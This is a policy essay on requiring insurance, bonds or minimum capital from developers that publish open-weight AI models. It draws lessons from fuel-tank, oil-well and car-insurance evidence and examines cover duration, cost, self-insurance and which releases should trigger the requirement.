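Private premiums depended heavily on the equipment. One large insurer charged a base premium of from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and added 10% to 20% for a past leak. Yin and colleagues calculated that an owner with three 25-year-old tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, at a cost of roughly $2,700, mainly in interest.

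| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal standards forced owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to nearly a quarter of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that comes to more than 3,000 avoided leaks, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

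About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. These sites cut their number of tanks by 16%, while the number hardly changed at comparable sites in the other two states. The number of tanks over 20 years old held steady at these sites but rose by 31% in Illinois. The other half came from closures. The sites that closed in Michigan had been more prone to leak, although the share that closed was no larger than in Illinois.

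Only one of the three states changed its system, which makes it hard to rule out other explanations. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so the federal standards might have helped it more than the other states even if it had kept its fund. The study's margins of error account for mistakes in the records, but not for other reasons one state's leaks might fall faster than another's. Yin and colleagues also had no direct records of what owners spent on prevention.

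Yin and colleagues doubt that owners hid leaks from private insurers to keep their premiums down, which would have made Michigan look better than it was. The fine for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's sites each year, and buyers normally test the soil before they purchase a site.

The researchers asked others to repeat the study in nine more states that had closed their funds. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), a companion paper, offers some support. According to Boomhower, it found that leaks fell in seven states after tank owners had to buy private insurance, but it relied on state totals, which show little about how individual owners responded.

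Tank owners in all three states had to prove they could pay, both before and after 1995. The Michigan study therefore compares two ways of meeting that mandate, and the one that charged owners according to their risk did better. It does not test whether having a mandate is better than having none.

### Moving the danger to firms that cannot pay

If a company expects to pay for harm that will appear decades later, it can leave the dangerous work to small firms that may no longer exist by then. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this in American industry. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) summarises their argument that the number of small firms in dangerous industries grew during the 1970s, while enforcement of liability for slow-acting hazards, such as workplace carcinogens, became more aggressive.

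Boomhower considers this kind of evidence weak because it compares industries that may differ in many ways besides their exposure to lawsuits. The same objection applies to a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin, which found fewer toxic releases in states with strict liability than in states that required proof of negligence, except among the smallest firms. Both results fit the theory but are not enough on their own to establish it.

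Newer research tracks individual oil wells as they change hands. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman assembled records on hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas. Low-earning wells change hands more often, and they tend to go to companies that also earn little. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. The gap was widest for wells that small firms held or bought.

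Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. A small firm with low running costs can keep an old well profitable, and wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production. But a large firm can also sell a well to avoid paying to plug it. An AI laboratory could similarly pass a finished model to a thinly funded company or foundation to publish. A mandate would stop this only if the new publisher had to provide as much cover as the laboratory would have needed.

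### Compulsory car insurance and road deaths

The main evidence that compulsory insurance can make people less careful comes from car insurance in the United States. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when most states made drivers buy liability insurance.

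Cohen and Dehejia used only the changes in coverage that the new laws caused, a method economists call instrumental variables. Simply comparing death rates with the share of drivers who have insurance would be misleading, because dangerous roads may also persuade more people to buy it. In their 2003 working paper of the same title, compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Each one-point fall in that share raised road deaths by about 2%. Together, these figures imply that a typical mandate raised deaths by nearly 5%.

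However, a direct comparison of deaths with and without the mandates showed no clear rise. The estimated effect was slightly negative in one version and slightly positive in another, and it was statistically significant only when the researchers also accounted for how states enforced the law. They suggest that drivers who bought insurance because of the law became less careful, while those who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now driving illegally.

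This explanation conflicts with the main estimate's assumption that the laws affected deaths only by changing who had insurance. Cohen and Dehejia reply that extra caution among uninsured drivers would hide some of the harm, so the true effect of insurance would be larger than their estimate. Their reply is reasonable, but the estimate also lost statistical significance when they used only the years close to each law, about a third of the data.

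Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Cohen and Dehejia cite a 2001 study by Derrig and colleagues that found no significant effect of compulsory insurance on death rates. *On the Road Again*, a later study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found an association between higher compulsory minimums and more deaths, though this could have other causes. Insurance probably makes some drivers less careful, but how many deaths this causes is uncertain.

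Cohen and Dehejia also examined no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause, and estimated that these laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Some earlier studies found a rise, some a fall and some no effect, but they did not separate no-fault rules from the compulsory insurance that usually came with them. If the estimate is right, the threat of a lawsuit affects how people drive even though they already have their own lives to protect.

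Cohen and Dehejia stress that compulsory car insurance compensates victims who would otherwise receive little or nothing. They did not weigh that benefit against the deaths, so none of this shows that compulsory insurance is a mistake.

### Price, inspection and timing

Three conditions help explain why financial requirements worked better for wells and tanks than for cars. Such requirements work better when the price of cover reflects the risk, the insurer can inspect the source of the harm, and the harm appears while the cover is in force.

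| Source of harm | Does the price follow the risk? | Can the insurer inspect the source? | Does harm appear while cover is in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas wells | Partly, through the firm's finances and record | Yes | Often |
| Fuel tanks, private insurance | Yes, up to tenfold | Yes | Usually |
| Fuel tanks, state funds | No | Yes, but the result did not change the fee | Usually |
| Cars | Partly, mainly after an accident | The car, but not most of the driving | Yes, almost at once |
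| Open-weight model before release | It could | Yes, if the developer cooperates | Harm from release has not begun |
| Open-weight model after release | Only for the developer's next release | The original weights, but not private copies | Perhaps not |

Inspection is easiest when safety depends on equipment. An insurer can learn a tank's age and material from a form and check them in one visit. Careful driving depends on moment-to-moment attention, which insurers could hardly observe in the period Cohen and Dehejia studied. Driving best meets the condition that harm follows promptly, so prompt harm alone is not enough to keep people careful.

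Owners of fuel tanks usually discover leak damage while they still have cover, even though corrosion takes years. Every tank system has needed a leak detector since 1993, and owners must have the ground checked when they remove a tank. Owners can also end the risk by digging up a tank or plugging a well.

An insurer could inspect an open-weight model before release, much as it could inspect a fuel tank before burial. The developer holds the weights and the records of how it trained and tested them. The insurer could run its own tests, try to remove the safeguards, and charge more or refuse cover if the results were bad. This works only if the tests help predict later harm.

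After release, the insurer can still test the original weights, but not copies that people have modified privately. Harm may also not appear until after the policy has lapsed. In this respect, open weights are more like the workplace carcinogens that Ringleb and Wiggins studied than like a leaking tank.

The Michigan results roughly show what a mandate on publishers could and could not achieve. Withholding the most dangerous models would be like closing the sites most likely to leak, and safer training and testing before release would be like buying better tanks. Once people have downloaded the weights, however, a publisher can do nothing equivalent to replacing old tanks at working sites.

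Insurers can reduce losses without controlling the model. Trout notes that they sometimes pay for safety research and spread safer technology. After a release, an insurer could pay to protect likely victims, for example by helping hospitals fix weaknesses in their software. It would have a financial reason to do so only while it still expected to pay for the harm.

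## Insurance policies, bonds and minimum capital after a release

People can keep copying a published model indefinitely, and as Özcan and colleagues note, nobody can recall it. But commercial liability insurance usually lasts a year at a time. A mandate on publishers must therefore specify how long the financial assurance must last as well as how large it must be. Only some instruments can outlive the developer that arranged them.

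A hypothetical case shows how insurance policies, bonds and minimum capital differ after a release. A developer publishes a model at the start of year one and closes at the end of year three. In year six, someone uses a downloaded copy to cause $500 million in damage, for which the developer would have been liable.

### Who makes the promise, and when it ends

| Instrument | What the developer provides | Who checks the developer | Who pays victims | If the developer is insolvent | When the promise ends |
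|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | A premium | The insurer, for safety and finances | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The insurer still pays for harm the policy covers | When the policy expires, usually after a year |
| Surety bond | A fee, sometimes with collateral | The surety, mainly for ability to repay | The surety, which then seeks repayment | The surety pays and bears the loss | When the surety cancels or the regulator releases it |
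| Cash deposit | The whole sum | The regulator, which confirms the deposit | Whoever holds the deposit | Victims can collect if the law keeps other creditors away from it | When the regulator returns the money |
| Letter of credit | A fee and a promise to repay the bank | The bank, for ability to repay | The bank | The bank pays and bears the loss | On its expiry date, unless the bank extends it |
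| Parent guarantee | A parent company's promise | The regulator, from the parent's accounts | The parent | The parent pays, if it can | On the date in the guarantee, or when the parent fails |
| Minimum capital | Proof of enough funds of its own | Auditors and the regulator | The developer | Victims share what is left with other creditors | In practice, when the money runs out |

Whichever instrument the developer uses, victims seeking compensation normally have to show that the developer owes them damages. With insurance, the policy must also cover the loss. A bank pays on a letter of credit when it receives the documents the letter specifies, without investigating the accident. The letter would probably name a regulator or trustee as the recipient, so victims would first have to convince that body of their claims. A bond's wording determines when it pays. One kind pays court judgments that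 the developer has left unpaid. Another could be forfeited if the developer broke a duty, such as by skipping a required safety test, even if nobody was hurt. The money would then go to the state unless the law directed it to later victims.

An insurer expects to bear the losses it covers, so it wants to know how likely they are. A surety, the company that backs a bond, expects the developer to repay it, as does a bank. Both therefore mainly want to know whether the developer could repay, and they may never look at the model. Because a solvent developer would have to repay, its own money is still at stake, which avoids the moral hazard of insurance. But if the developer could not repay, the surety would bear the loss much as an insurer does, and would have a similar reason to examine the safety testing or refuse the bond.

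A parent guarantee could prevent a laboratory from escaping the mandate by publishing its model through a poorly funded subsidiary. The guarantee adds little if the same disaster would bankrupt both companies.

Minimum capital is the weakest of the six after a release, because the developer may have spent the money by year six. The law could require the developer to keep the capital for longer, but the usual penalty for a shortfall is a ban on the activity, which would come too late to prevent the release.

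Lapsed insurance raises the same difficulty, because a state cannot withdraw an uninsured model the way it can take an uninsured car off the road. US federal rules for hazardous-waste sites offer one solution. Operators can use a letter of credit to guarantee the cost of closing a site. If the bank decides not to extend the letter and the operator does not arrange a replacement in time, the regulator draws the money and places it in a trust. A similar rule for publishers would move $500 million into a trust when the developer closed in year three, and the money would still be there in year six.

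### Three kinds of policy when the harm comes late

An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, no matter when victims claim. If the developer bought one each year until it closed, the three policies would cover harm in years one to three even if victims sued in year ten, but not harm in year six, when no policy was in force.

Insurers learned from asbestos how dangerous long delays can be. Trout describes how workers exposed in the 1950s and 1960s brought very costly lawsuits decades later, and how occurrence policies can leave insurers responsible for exposures that old. An occurrence policy covers claims made after it ends, but only for harm that happened while it was in force. The asbestos workers breathed in the fibres during that time, whereas the victims in the invented case are not harmed until three years after the last policy has ended.

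The policy wording could treat the release as the insured event, so that the first year's policy covered all the harm that followed. Few insurers would want to sell a one-year policy that left them liable indefinitely.

A claims-made policy covers only claims made during the policy period. When the policy ends, the developer may be able to buy an extended reporting period, which gives victims more time to claim. Suppose a developer releases a model in year one, closes at the end of year three and buys a three-year extension. Some policies require the careless act to have happened before the policy ended. The release meets that condition, so the insurer would pay a claim made by the end of year six. Other policies require the injury itself to have happened before the policy ended, so no extension, however long, would cover harm in year six.

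Even under the more generous wording, victims harmed in November of year six who took until February to trace the model would be too late to claim. The developer also has to pay for the extension when it is closing down and may have no money. A mandate could avoid this by making developers buy the extension before they publish.

The third option is a single premium, paid at release, for a fixed term of cover. Some countries already require similar cover for new buildings, lasting ten years. A ten-year policy on an occurrence basis would cover the harm in year six even if the developer had closed. The table compares the options, assuming that the developer bought yearly cover until it closed and, for claims-made policies, the three-year extension.

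| Cover | Harm in year 2, claim in year 5 | Harm and claim in year 6 | Harm in year 6, claim in year 8 | Harm in year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly occurrence policies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claims-made, careless act must precede the end of the policy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claims-made, injury must precede the end of the policy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Single premium for ten years, occurrence basis | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

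The single premium fits an open release best, but it has weaknesses. If the policy has one limit of $500 million for the whole term, and an accident in year two uses up $400 million, only $100 million remains for victims in year six. The insurer also has to set the price once and cannot correct it at renewal. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* points out that courts can change the law in the meantime, so that a developer can be sued over training it did years ago, on grounds nobody expected when the insurer wrote the policy.

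Trout reports a suggestion that underwriters, the staff who decide what to cover and at what price, may charge too little for slow-developing risks because they gain from selling policies now and their successors deal with the claims. The insurer could then become judgment-proof itself. Trout would accept only insurers with a high financial-strength rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best. This safeguard matters more for a ten-year commitment than for a one-year one, but a rating at the time of sale does not guarantee that the insurer will still be sound in year ten.

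Lawmakers could also narrow the gap by limiting how long developers are liable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would make frontier developers that release weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of the release. Strict liability would not cover later harm, but victims could still sue for negligence because the bill preserves other claims.

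A five-year occurrence policy would match the bill's strict liability, but a five-year claims-made policy would not, because victims have six years to sue from when they discover the injury or reasonably should have. Someone hurt at the end of year five could sue in year eleven, or later if the injury was hard to detect.

The bill requires no insurance, bond or minimum capital. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. By Shavell's reasoning, that incentive is much weaker for a developer that could not pay damages.

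### Claiming directly from the insurer

Victims ordinarily sue the developer, and its insurer pays what the developer owes. This becomes difficult if the developer no longer exists. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, victims can normally sue a company for three years after it dissolves, though a court can extend that period. If the developer in the invented case dissolved as soon as it closed, the three years would run out at the end of year six.

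Under a direct-action rule, victims can claim directly from the insurer. Faure and Li recommend considering such a rule if the law makes developers prove they can pay. They base the idea on European car insurance, which lets a person hit by a car claim from the car's insurer. The insurer may later try to recover the money from anyone else who contributed to the accident, but the victim does not have to wait while the insurer and the car's manufacturer argue over who was at fault.

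The European car insurance rules also stop insurers from using policy defences against victims. A policy defence is a reason in the insurance contract for refusing to pay. If a developer hid a bad test result when it applied for cover, or broke a promise to have outsiders test the model before release, the insurer could normally reject the claim. Under the car insurance rule, it would have to pay the victims and then seek repayment from the developer.

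Requiring an insurer to pay even when the developer has broken a policy condition protects victims but somewhat weakens prevention. Trout lists refusing to pay as one of the tools insurers use to keep policyholders careful. If the developer is still in business, the threat of having to repay the insurer has much the same effect. If it has closed, the insurer has nobody to pursue and bears the loss. The memo suggests milder penalties for breaking a condition, such as a higher premium or a larger deductible, but these also work only if the developer still exists. An insurer that had to pay regardless would have to verify the developer's promises before the weights were released.

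Direct action doesn't make it easier to prove that the model caused the harm or that the developer was at fault, and it doesn't extend a policy that has already ended. Faure and Li therefore suggest that if the real aim is compensation, a guarantee fund may have to pay when the security no longer applies or when victims cannot identify which AI application hurt them. Untraceable copies of open-weight models could make the second problem common.

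Legal fees can also reduce what victims receive. The memo describes policies in which defence costs come out of the same limit as damages. If lawyers cost $60 million under a policy with a $500 million limit, $440 million is left for damages. An insurer that controls the defence often has reason to settle early under such a policy, because each month of litigation uses up more of the limit. Some policies let the policyholder refuse a settlement, and a developer that feared an unfavourable precedent might continue litigating. A mandate could require insurers to pay defence costs on top of the limit, though premiums would rise.

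If victims can easily find out who insures a developer, more of them may sue. The memo cites research on shareholder lawsuits against companies that had to disclose what they paid to insure their directors. Courts dismissed a larger share of the cases after disclosure, which suggests that visible insurance attracted weak claims. Visible insurance may also help people with good claims who would otherwise have given up, and the memo does not treat an increase in lawsuits as necessarily harmful.

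### When the developer could have its bond back

An oil company can recover its bond after it plugs the well. Because a publisher of model weights has no comparable step, lawmakers would have to choose another time to return the money.

A fixed term is the simplest choice. Everyone knows the end date in advance, so a surety can price the bond and the developer can plan. The right length depends on how quickly the expected harm from a model declines. If it halved every year, the first five years would account for about 97% of the total. If it fell by only 10% a year, the first five years would account for 41% and the first ten for 65%. Nobody has a long enough record of powerful open models to say which pattern is closer to reality.

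A step-down would instead reduce the bond as other models caught up. Once anyone can download several equally capable models, an attacker gains little from using the old one. The developer's expected liability may also fall, since victims would find it harder to show that the harm would not have happened without its model. A regulator might therefore cut a $500 million bond to $250 million when equally capable open models became common, and return the rest when the model was clearly outdated.

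Linking the bond to the difference the release makes requires someone to measure that difference. A comparison on general tests could miss the one dangerous skill in which the old model is still unusually good, and later fine-tuning or new software tools could make the model more dangerous than it was at release. The comparison should give little weight to hosted models, because their owners can refuse to serve an attacker.

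Step-downs could also encourage further releases. A developer could recover its money sooner by publishing a stronger model, and it would benefit when a rival published one carelessly. The regulator could reduce this problem by counting only models from unrelated developers that had provided their own security. Victims would still be no safer, because each developer's bond would shrink as others published similar models, even though the total danger might be growing.

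With permanent forfeiture, the state would keep the money whatever happened, so the payment would in effect be a tax on publishing. It could pay for harm in year six or year thirty, as long as the fund lasted, and would discourage releases worth less to the developer than the tax. But a flat payment gives the developer no financial reward for testing the model well, because the developer loses the same amount either way.

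Trout makes the same criticism of compensation funds such as the US oil-spill fund, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel. In theory, such funds should produce the worst moral hazard of any arrangement, and Trout considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The state could charge developers less for models that did well in safety tests before release, which would restore some of their incentive to take care.

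Requiring the full bond for a fixed minimum term and then reducing it seems the most workable approach. The minimum term would stop a developer from getting its money back within months because a competitor had released a stronger model. The bond would still not cover harm that occurred after it was returned, and a developer that had closed by then could not pay for that harm.

### What it costs to tie up $500 million

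A developer that deposits $500 million cannot spend that money on chips or staff. Suppose the deposit earns 4% a year, while the developer could earn 12% by investing in its own business. The 8% difference costs the developer $40 million a year, or $200 million over five years. If a surety charged 2% a year, a bond for the same amount would cost $10 million a year. These percentages are invented, but the bond is cheaper whenever the surety's fee is less than the difference between the two returns.

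That advantage depends on the surety trusting the developer to repay. If the surety demanded the full $500 million in cash as collateral, the developer would pay the fee and lose the use of that money, at a total cost of $50 million a year. If the surety accepted a financially weak developer without collateral, it would take on the risk of the model causing harm and would have to charge for that risk, so cheap bonds are easiest to get for financially strong developers, which need them least.

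Trout gives actual price ranges for liability insurance. The table applies them to $500 million of cover.

| Type of insurance | Yearly premium as a share of the policy limit | Yearly premium for $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cyber insurance | 0.05% to 0.5% | $250,000 to $2.5 million |
| Typical insurance for technology companies' professional errors | 0.3% to 3% | $1.5 million to $15 million |
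| Compulsory catastrophe cover for a frontier AI developer | About 6% to 10% | $30 million to $50 million |

Trout estimated the last range from conversations with insurers. It applies to cover of a few hundred million dollars, and Trout expects most insurers to refuse much more than $500 million. At those rates, insurance would cost about as much per year as maintaining the cash deposit in the example. In a disaster, however, the insurer would bear the loss, while a developer that used a deposit would lose the $500 million on top of the yearly cost.

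A large technology company that already keeps billions in safe investments could set aside $500 million at little extra cost. A small company might be unable to afford even the yearly cost. In the example, the deposit would cost $40 million a year, which is more than Mistral's annualised revenue in Trout's figures.

### Whether rich developers may insure themselves

Many large companies own a pure captive, an insurance company that insures only its owner. Trout explains that captives are cheaper to run than ordinary insurers, can tailor the policy, and let the parent share less information with outsiders. They can also buy cover from reinsurers, which insure insurers. Captives are already spreading in AI for another purpose, to cover data centres' physical risks. According to Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, these risks are likely to drive rapid growth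 in captive insurance.

Trout would not let developers satisfy a mandate with pure captives or by simply showing that they hold enough assets. Trout's reason is that racing and overconfidence distort developers' behaviour more than a lack of money does. A captive is unlikely to overrule the company that owns it, so if an overconfident founder thinks a release is safe, the captive will probably price it as safe. An ordinary insurer that took too much risk might lose its rating and then its customers, but a captive has no outside customers to lose.

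Trout also worries that competition would suffer if the largest developers insured themselves, because smaller ones would have to find cover in a market without its biggest buyers. Barring captives would push the large companies into the same arrangement as everyone else. Trout would prefer that arrangement to be a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), which Trout wrote with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, makes the case for one.

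Faure and Li take nearly the opposite position. They argue that a rule accepting only insurance would make insurers the licensing authority for AI, since a developer that could not buy a policy could not operate. Insurers often avoid new and specialised risks because they lack data, so companies in those fields rely heavily on their own reserves or captive insurers. When the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by BP, exploded in 2010, BP had no insurance for the disaster but paid for enormous damage out of its own resources.

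Laws in other fields usually accept alternatives to insurance too. Faure and Li found no international convention that accepts only insurance as proof of ability to pay. The nuclear conventions allow "other financial security", and the European Commission's guidance on storing carbon dioxide underground lists funds, escrow accounts, bank guarantees and letters of credit. Faure and Li acknowledge that self-insurance fails if the company runs out of money, but think an authority could monitor that risk.

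The two sides disagree about what an insurance mandate is for. One side wants to make sure victims get paid, which a company as rich as BP can do without an insurer. The other wants someone outside the company to judge the danger, which self-insurance does not provide. BP's case supports both views, because BP could pay the victims, but having a great deal of its own money at risk did not prevent the accident.

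AI companies may have to bear some of these losses themselves. Insurance Journal (2025) carried a report that OpenAI had discussed setting aside investors' money and creating a captive insurer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* puts OpenAI's reported cover at about $300 million. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, writes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Under a strict ban on self-insurance, such companies could publish powerful weights only if outside insurers were willing to sell much larger policies.

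The case for unrestricted self-insurance is weaker for open-weight developers than it was for BP, because a developer may no longer be rich when the claims arrive. A captive insurer is a legally separate company, so its funds can survive the parent's failure if it actually holds them. But captives sometimes lend their funds back to the parent, in which case the two may fail together.

A regulator could allow captives on stricter terms. The captive would have to hold safe assets unconnected with its parent and keep its cover in force for the full term, even if the parent closed. The regulator could also require an unrelated insurer to take a share of every loss. That insurer would have its own reason to examine the model before release, which would meet part of Trout's objection without requiring the market to supply the whole amount.

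## Which releases would need cover, and how much

A law that required cover for every published model would apply to students' coursework as well as the most capable systems. Lawmakers would have to decide which releases need cover, who must hold it, and how much. They could base the requirement on the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities, or the developer's size.

### Training compute

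Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a convenient trigger for requiring cover because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can check it against records of chip use. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the U.S. bill's threshold.

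A figure Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 suggests that the higher threshold is badly placed. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on social media that the count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that "most" leaves room for the very largest Claude models to have used more.

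Anthropic does not publish its weights, but a developer with equally efficient methods could publish a model as capable as many of these without reaching the House bill's threshold.

The problem grows as training becomes more efficient. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 achieve the same result with about a third of the compute. If a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls to a third each year, a developer could reach it with 10^26 operations after one year and about 3 × 10^25 after two, well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. The Act would require the regulator to consider efficiency gains when setting the threshold, but would let it only raise the threshold. Only Congress could lower it to account for those gains.

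A compute threshold can also miss small models trained on a large model's answers, because the bill's definition counts only the operations used to train the small model itself.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, praises loss as a research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. For an insurance rule, the drawback is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into a network.

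### Measured capability

A threshold based on capability would target the danger more directly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* already combines many tests into one scale, but an insurer pays for particular harms, and a model with a middling overall score could be unusually capable of causing one of them. The threshold would work better if it named specific dangerous skills, such as breaking into a defended network or helping a novice grow a dangerous virus.

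For open weights, the testers would have to remove the model's safeguards before measuring anything, because some people who download it will do the same. The testers would also have to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task and give it the software tools an attacker would use.

The result also depends on how long the model may work on each problem. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limits on computing power during tests changes measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that AI agents can solve. As an invented example, suppose the law required cover for any model that completed half of a set of 40 hacking tasks. A model might complete 16 on a budget of $10 per task and 23 on a budget of $500, so it would need cover only if tested on the larger budget. The law would therefore have to specify a budget, and a sensible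 one would be what a well-funded attacker could spend, with some allowance for cheaper computing later.

The tests would need regular replacement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the capabilities it tracks are also getting harder to measure.

The choice of tester also matters. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares private AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were under pressure to be lenient because the issuers of securities chose and paid them. Weil would have insurers assess the models instead, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. That works well once a developer needs insurance, but insurers are poorly placed to decide whether it needs any, because they gain a customer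 each time they find that a model requires cover. A tester assigned by the regulator and paid from a fee on developers would have less reason to favor either result.

A rule could combine compute and capability. Models trained with more than a low threshold of compute, perhaps 10^25 floating-point operations or less, would have to be tested, and the results would determine which models need cover. The regulator would also need the power to require a test for a smaller model that looked dangerous. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure, since the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. The drawback is that a university whose model exceeded the threshold would have to pay for a test even if the model turned out to be harmless.

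### Developer size

Developer size is the easiest trigger to apply because it can be checked in company accounts. The FRONTIER Act uses two size tiers for its heavier duties. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

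These tiers make sense for audits, which big companies can afford, but for financial assurance they would cover the developers least likely to need it. A company with $5 billion in revenue is much more likely to be able to pay a judgment than a non-profit that has used $1 billion of donated computing time and earned nothing, yet the non-profit would not count even as "large". By Shavell's reasoning, thinly funded developers are the ones whose incentives a mandate would improve. A size trigger would exempt them and give a rich company a reason to publish through a small unrelated partner. The bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending together, which would stop a company from using its own subsidiary that way.

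### Who would have to hold the cover

The original developer is the natural choice to carry the insurance, because it decides whether to release the weights and can still change the model beforehand. Weil proposes that policies cover a developer's whole business rather than individual models, so that developers wouldn't need a new policy for every small update. A significant change, such as a move from hosted access to open weights, would require the insurer to reassess the risk. But Weil also expects policies to run for a year at a time, so the law would have to require longer cover after an open release.

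Requiring cover from fine-tuners is harder. A volunteer who strips the safeguards from a published model and uploads the result has made misuse easier, but is unlikely to find an insurer. If the original model was above the capability line, it should already have been tested on the assumption that someone would do this, and the developer's cover should include the consequences. Requiring the volunteer to hold separate cover would add little money for claims. But if the original was below the line and a company's fine-tuning took it across, the company created the danger and should hold the cover.

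A law would need careful wording to separate the two. Under the FRONTIER Act, the compute of the original training run counts towards the total for a fine-tuned version. A laboratory that spent a few hundred dollars adjusting someone else's model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, might therefore count as a frontier developer. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill on liability for AI products, defines a substantial modification by its effect. The definition includes changes to a product's purpose or function but excludes those that only reduce a risk. An insurance rule could include the same exception, so that a university that made a model safer would not have to insure it.

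Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could check for cover more easily than they could buy it. A site that had to insure every model it stored would be taking on risks it had no part in creating, and would probably remove any model it had doubts about. Sites could instead require a certificate of insurance before accepting a model that needs cover. The certificate could include a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if even one number in the weights changes. The site could then confirm that an upload was the insured version, but it would not recognise a slightly altered copy, which would have a different fingerprint.

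A foreign developer may have no reason to comply. The EU's AI Act requires developers outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it, though it exempts open-source models without systemic risk. An insurance rule could also require a representative, or it could place the duty on the first domestic company to offer the foreign model commercially, much as product law often makes importers liable. Neither option would cover someone who downloaded the weights from abroad. If the rule applied only to domestic publishers, the most capable uninsured models would come from other countries, and their domestic victims would be no better protected.

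### When a missing certificate would come to light

| Stage | Who could notice | What the authorities could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The cloud company or the owner of the chips | Ask the developer how it intends to obtain cover |
| Before publication | The regulator, if developers must register first | Forbid or delay the release |
| At upload | The hosting site | Have the site refuse the files |
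| After the first downloads | Anyone who checks the register | Fine the developer and order sites to remove the files |
| After harm | Victims and their lawyers | Award damages that the developer may be unable to pay |

Only the first three stages protect victims fully. The FRONTIER Act already has a step at which a certificate could be required. A large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, and the bill's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. But the penalty for a missing statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. At the rates Trout collected from insurers, $500 million of catastrophe cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, so an insurance rule with the same penalty would be cheaper to break than to follow.

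Opinions differ on how much it would achieve to remove a model's weights after publication. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng's view that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that most people would need a site such as Hugging Face to find the files or a cloud company such as Amazon to run them, and that American law reaches both. A banned model would still be available where stolen credit cards are sold, MacCarthy argues, but ordinary businesses do not shop there. MacCarthy sees the real difficulty as controlling facilities and companies abroad, which would require international cooperation, especially with China.

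MacCarthy's argument is persuasive for casual misuse but weaker for determined attackers, who may have saved a copy on the first day. Taking down the files may reduce later harm, but it provides no money for harm done with existing copies. The regulator would do better to require the developer to buy cover late, even at a high price, than to only order the files removed.

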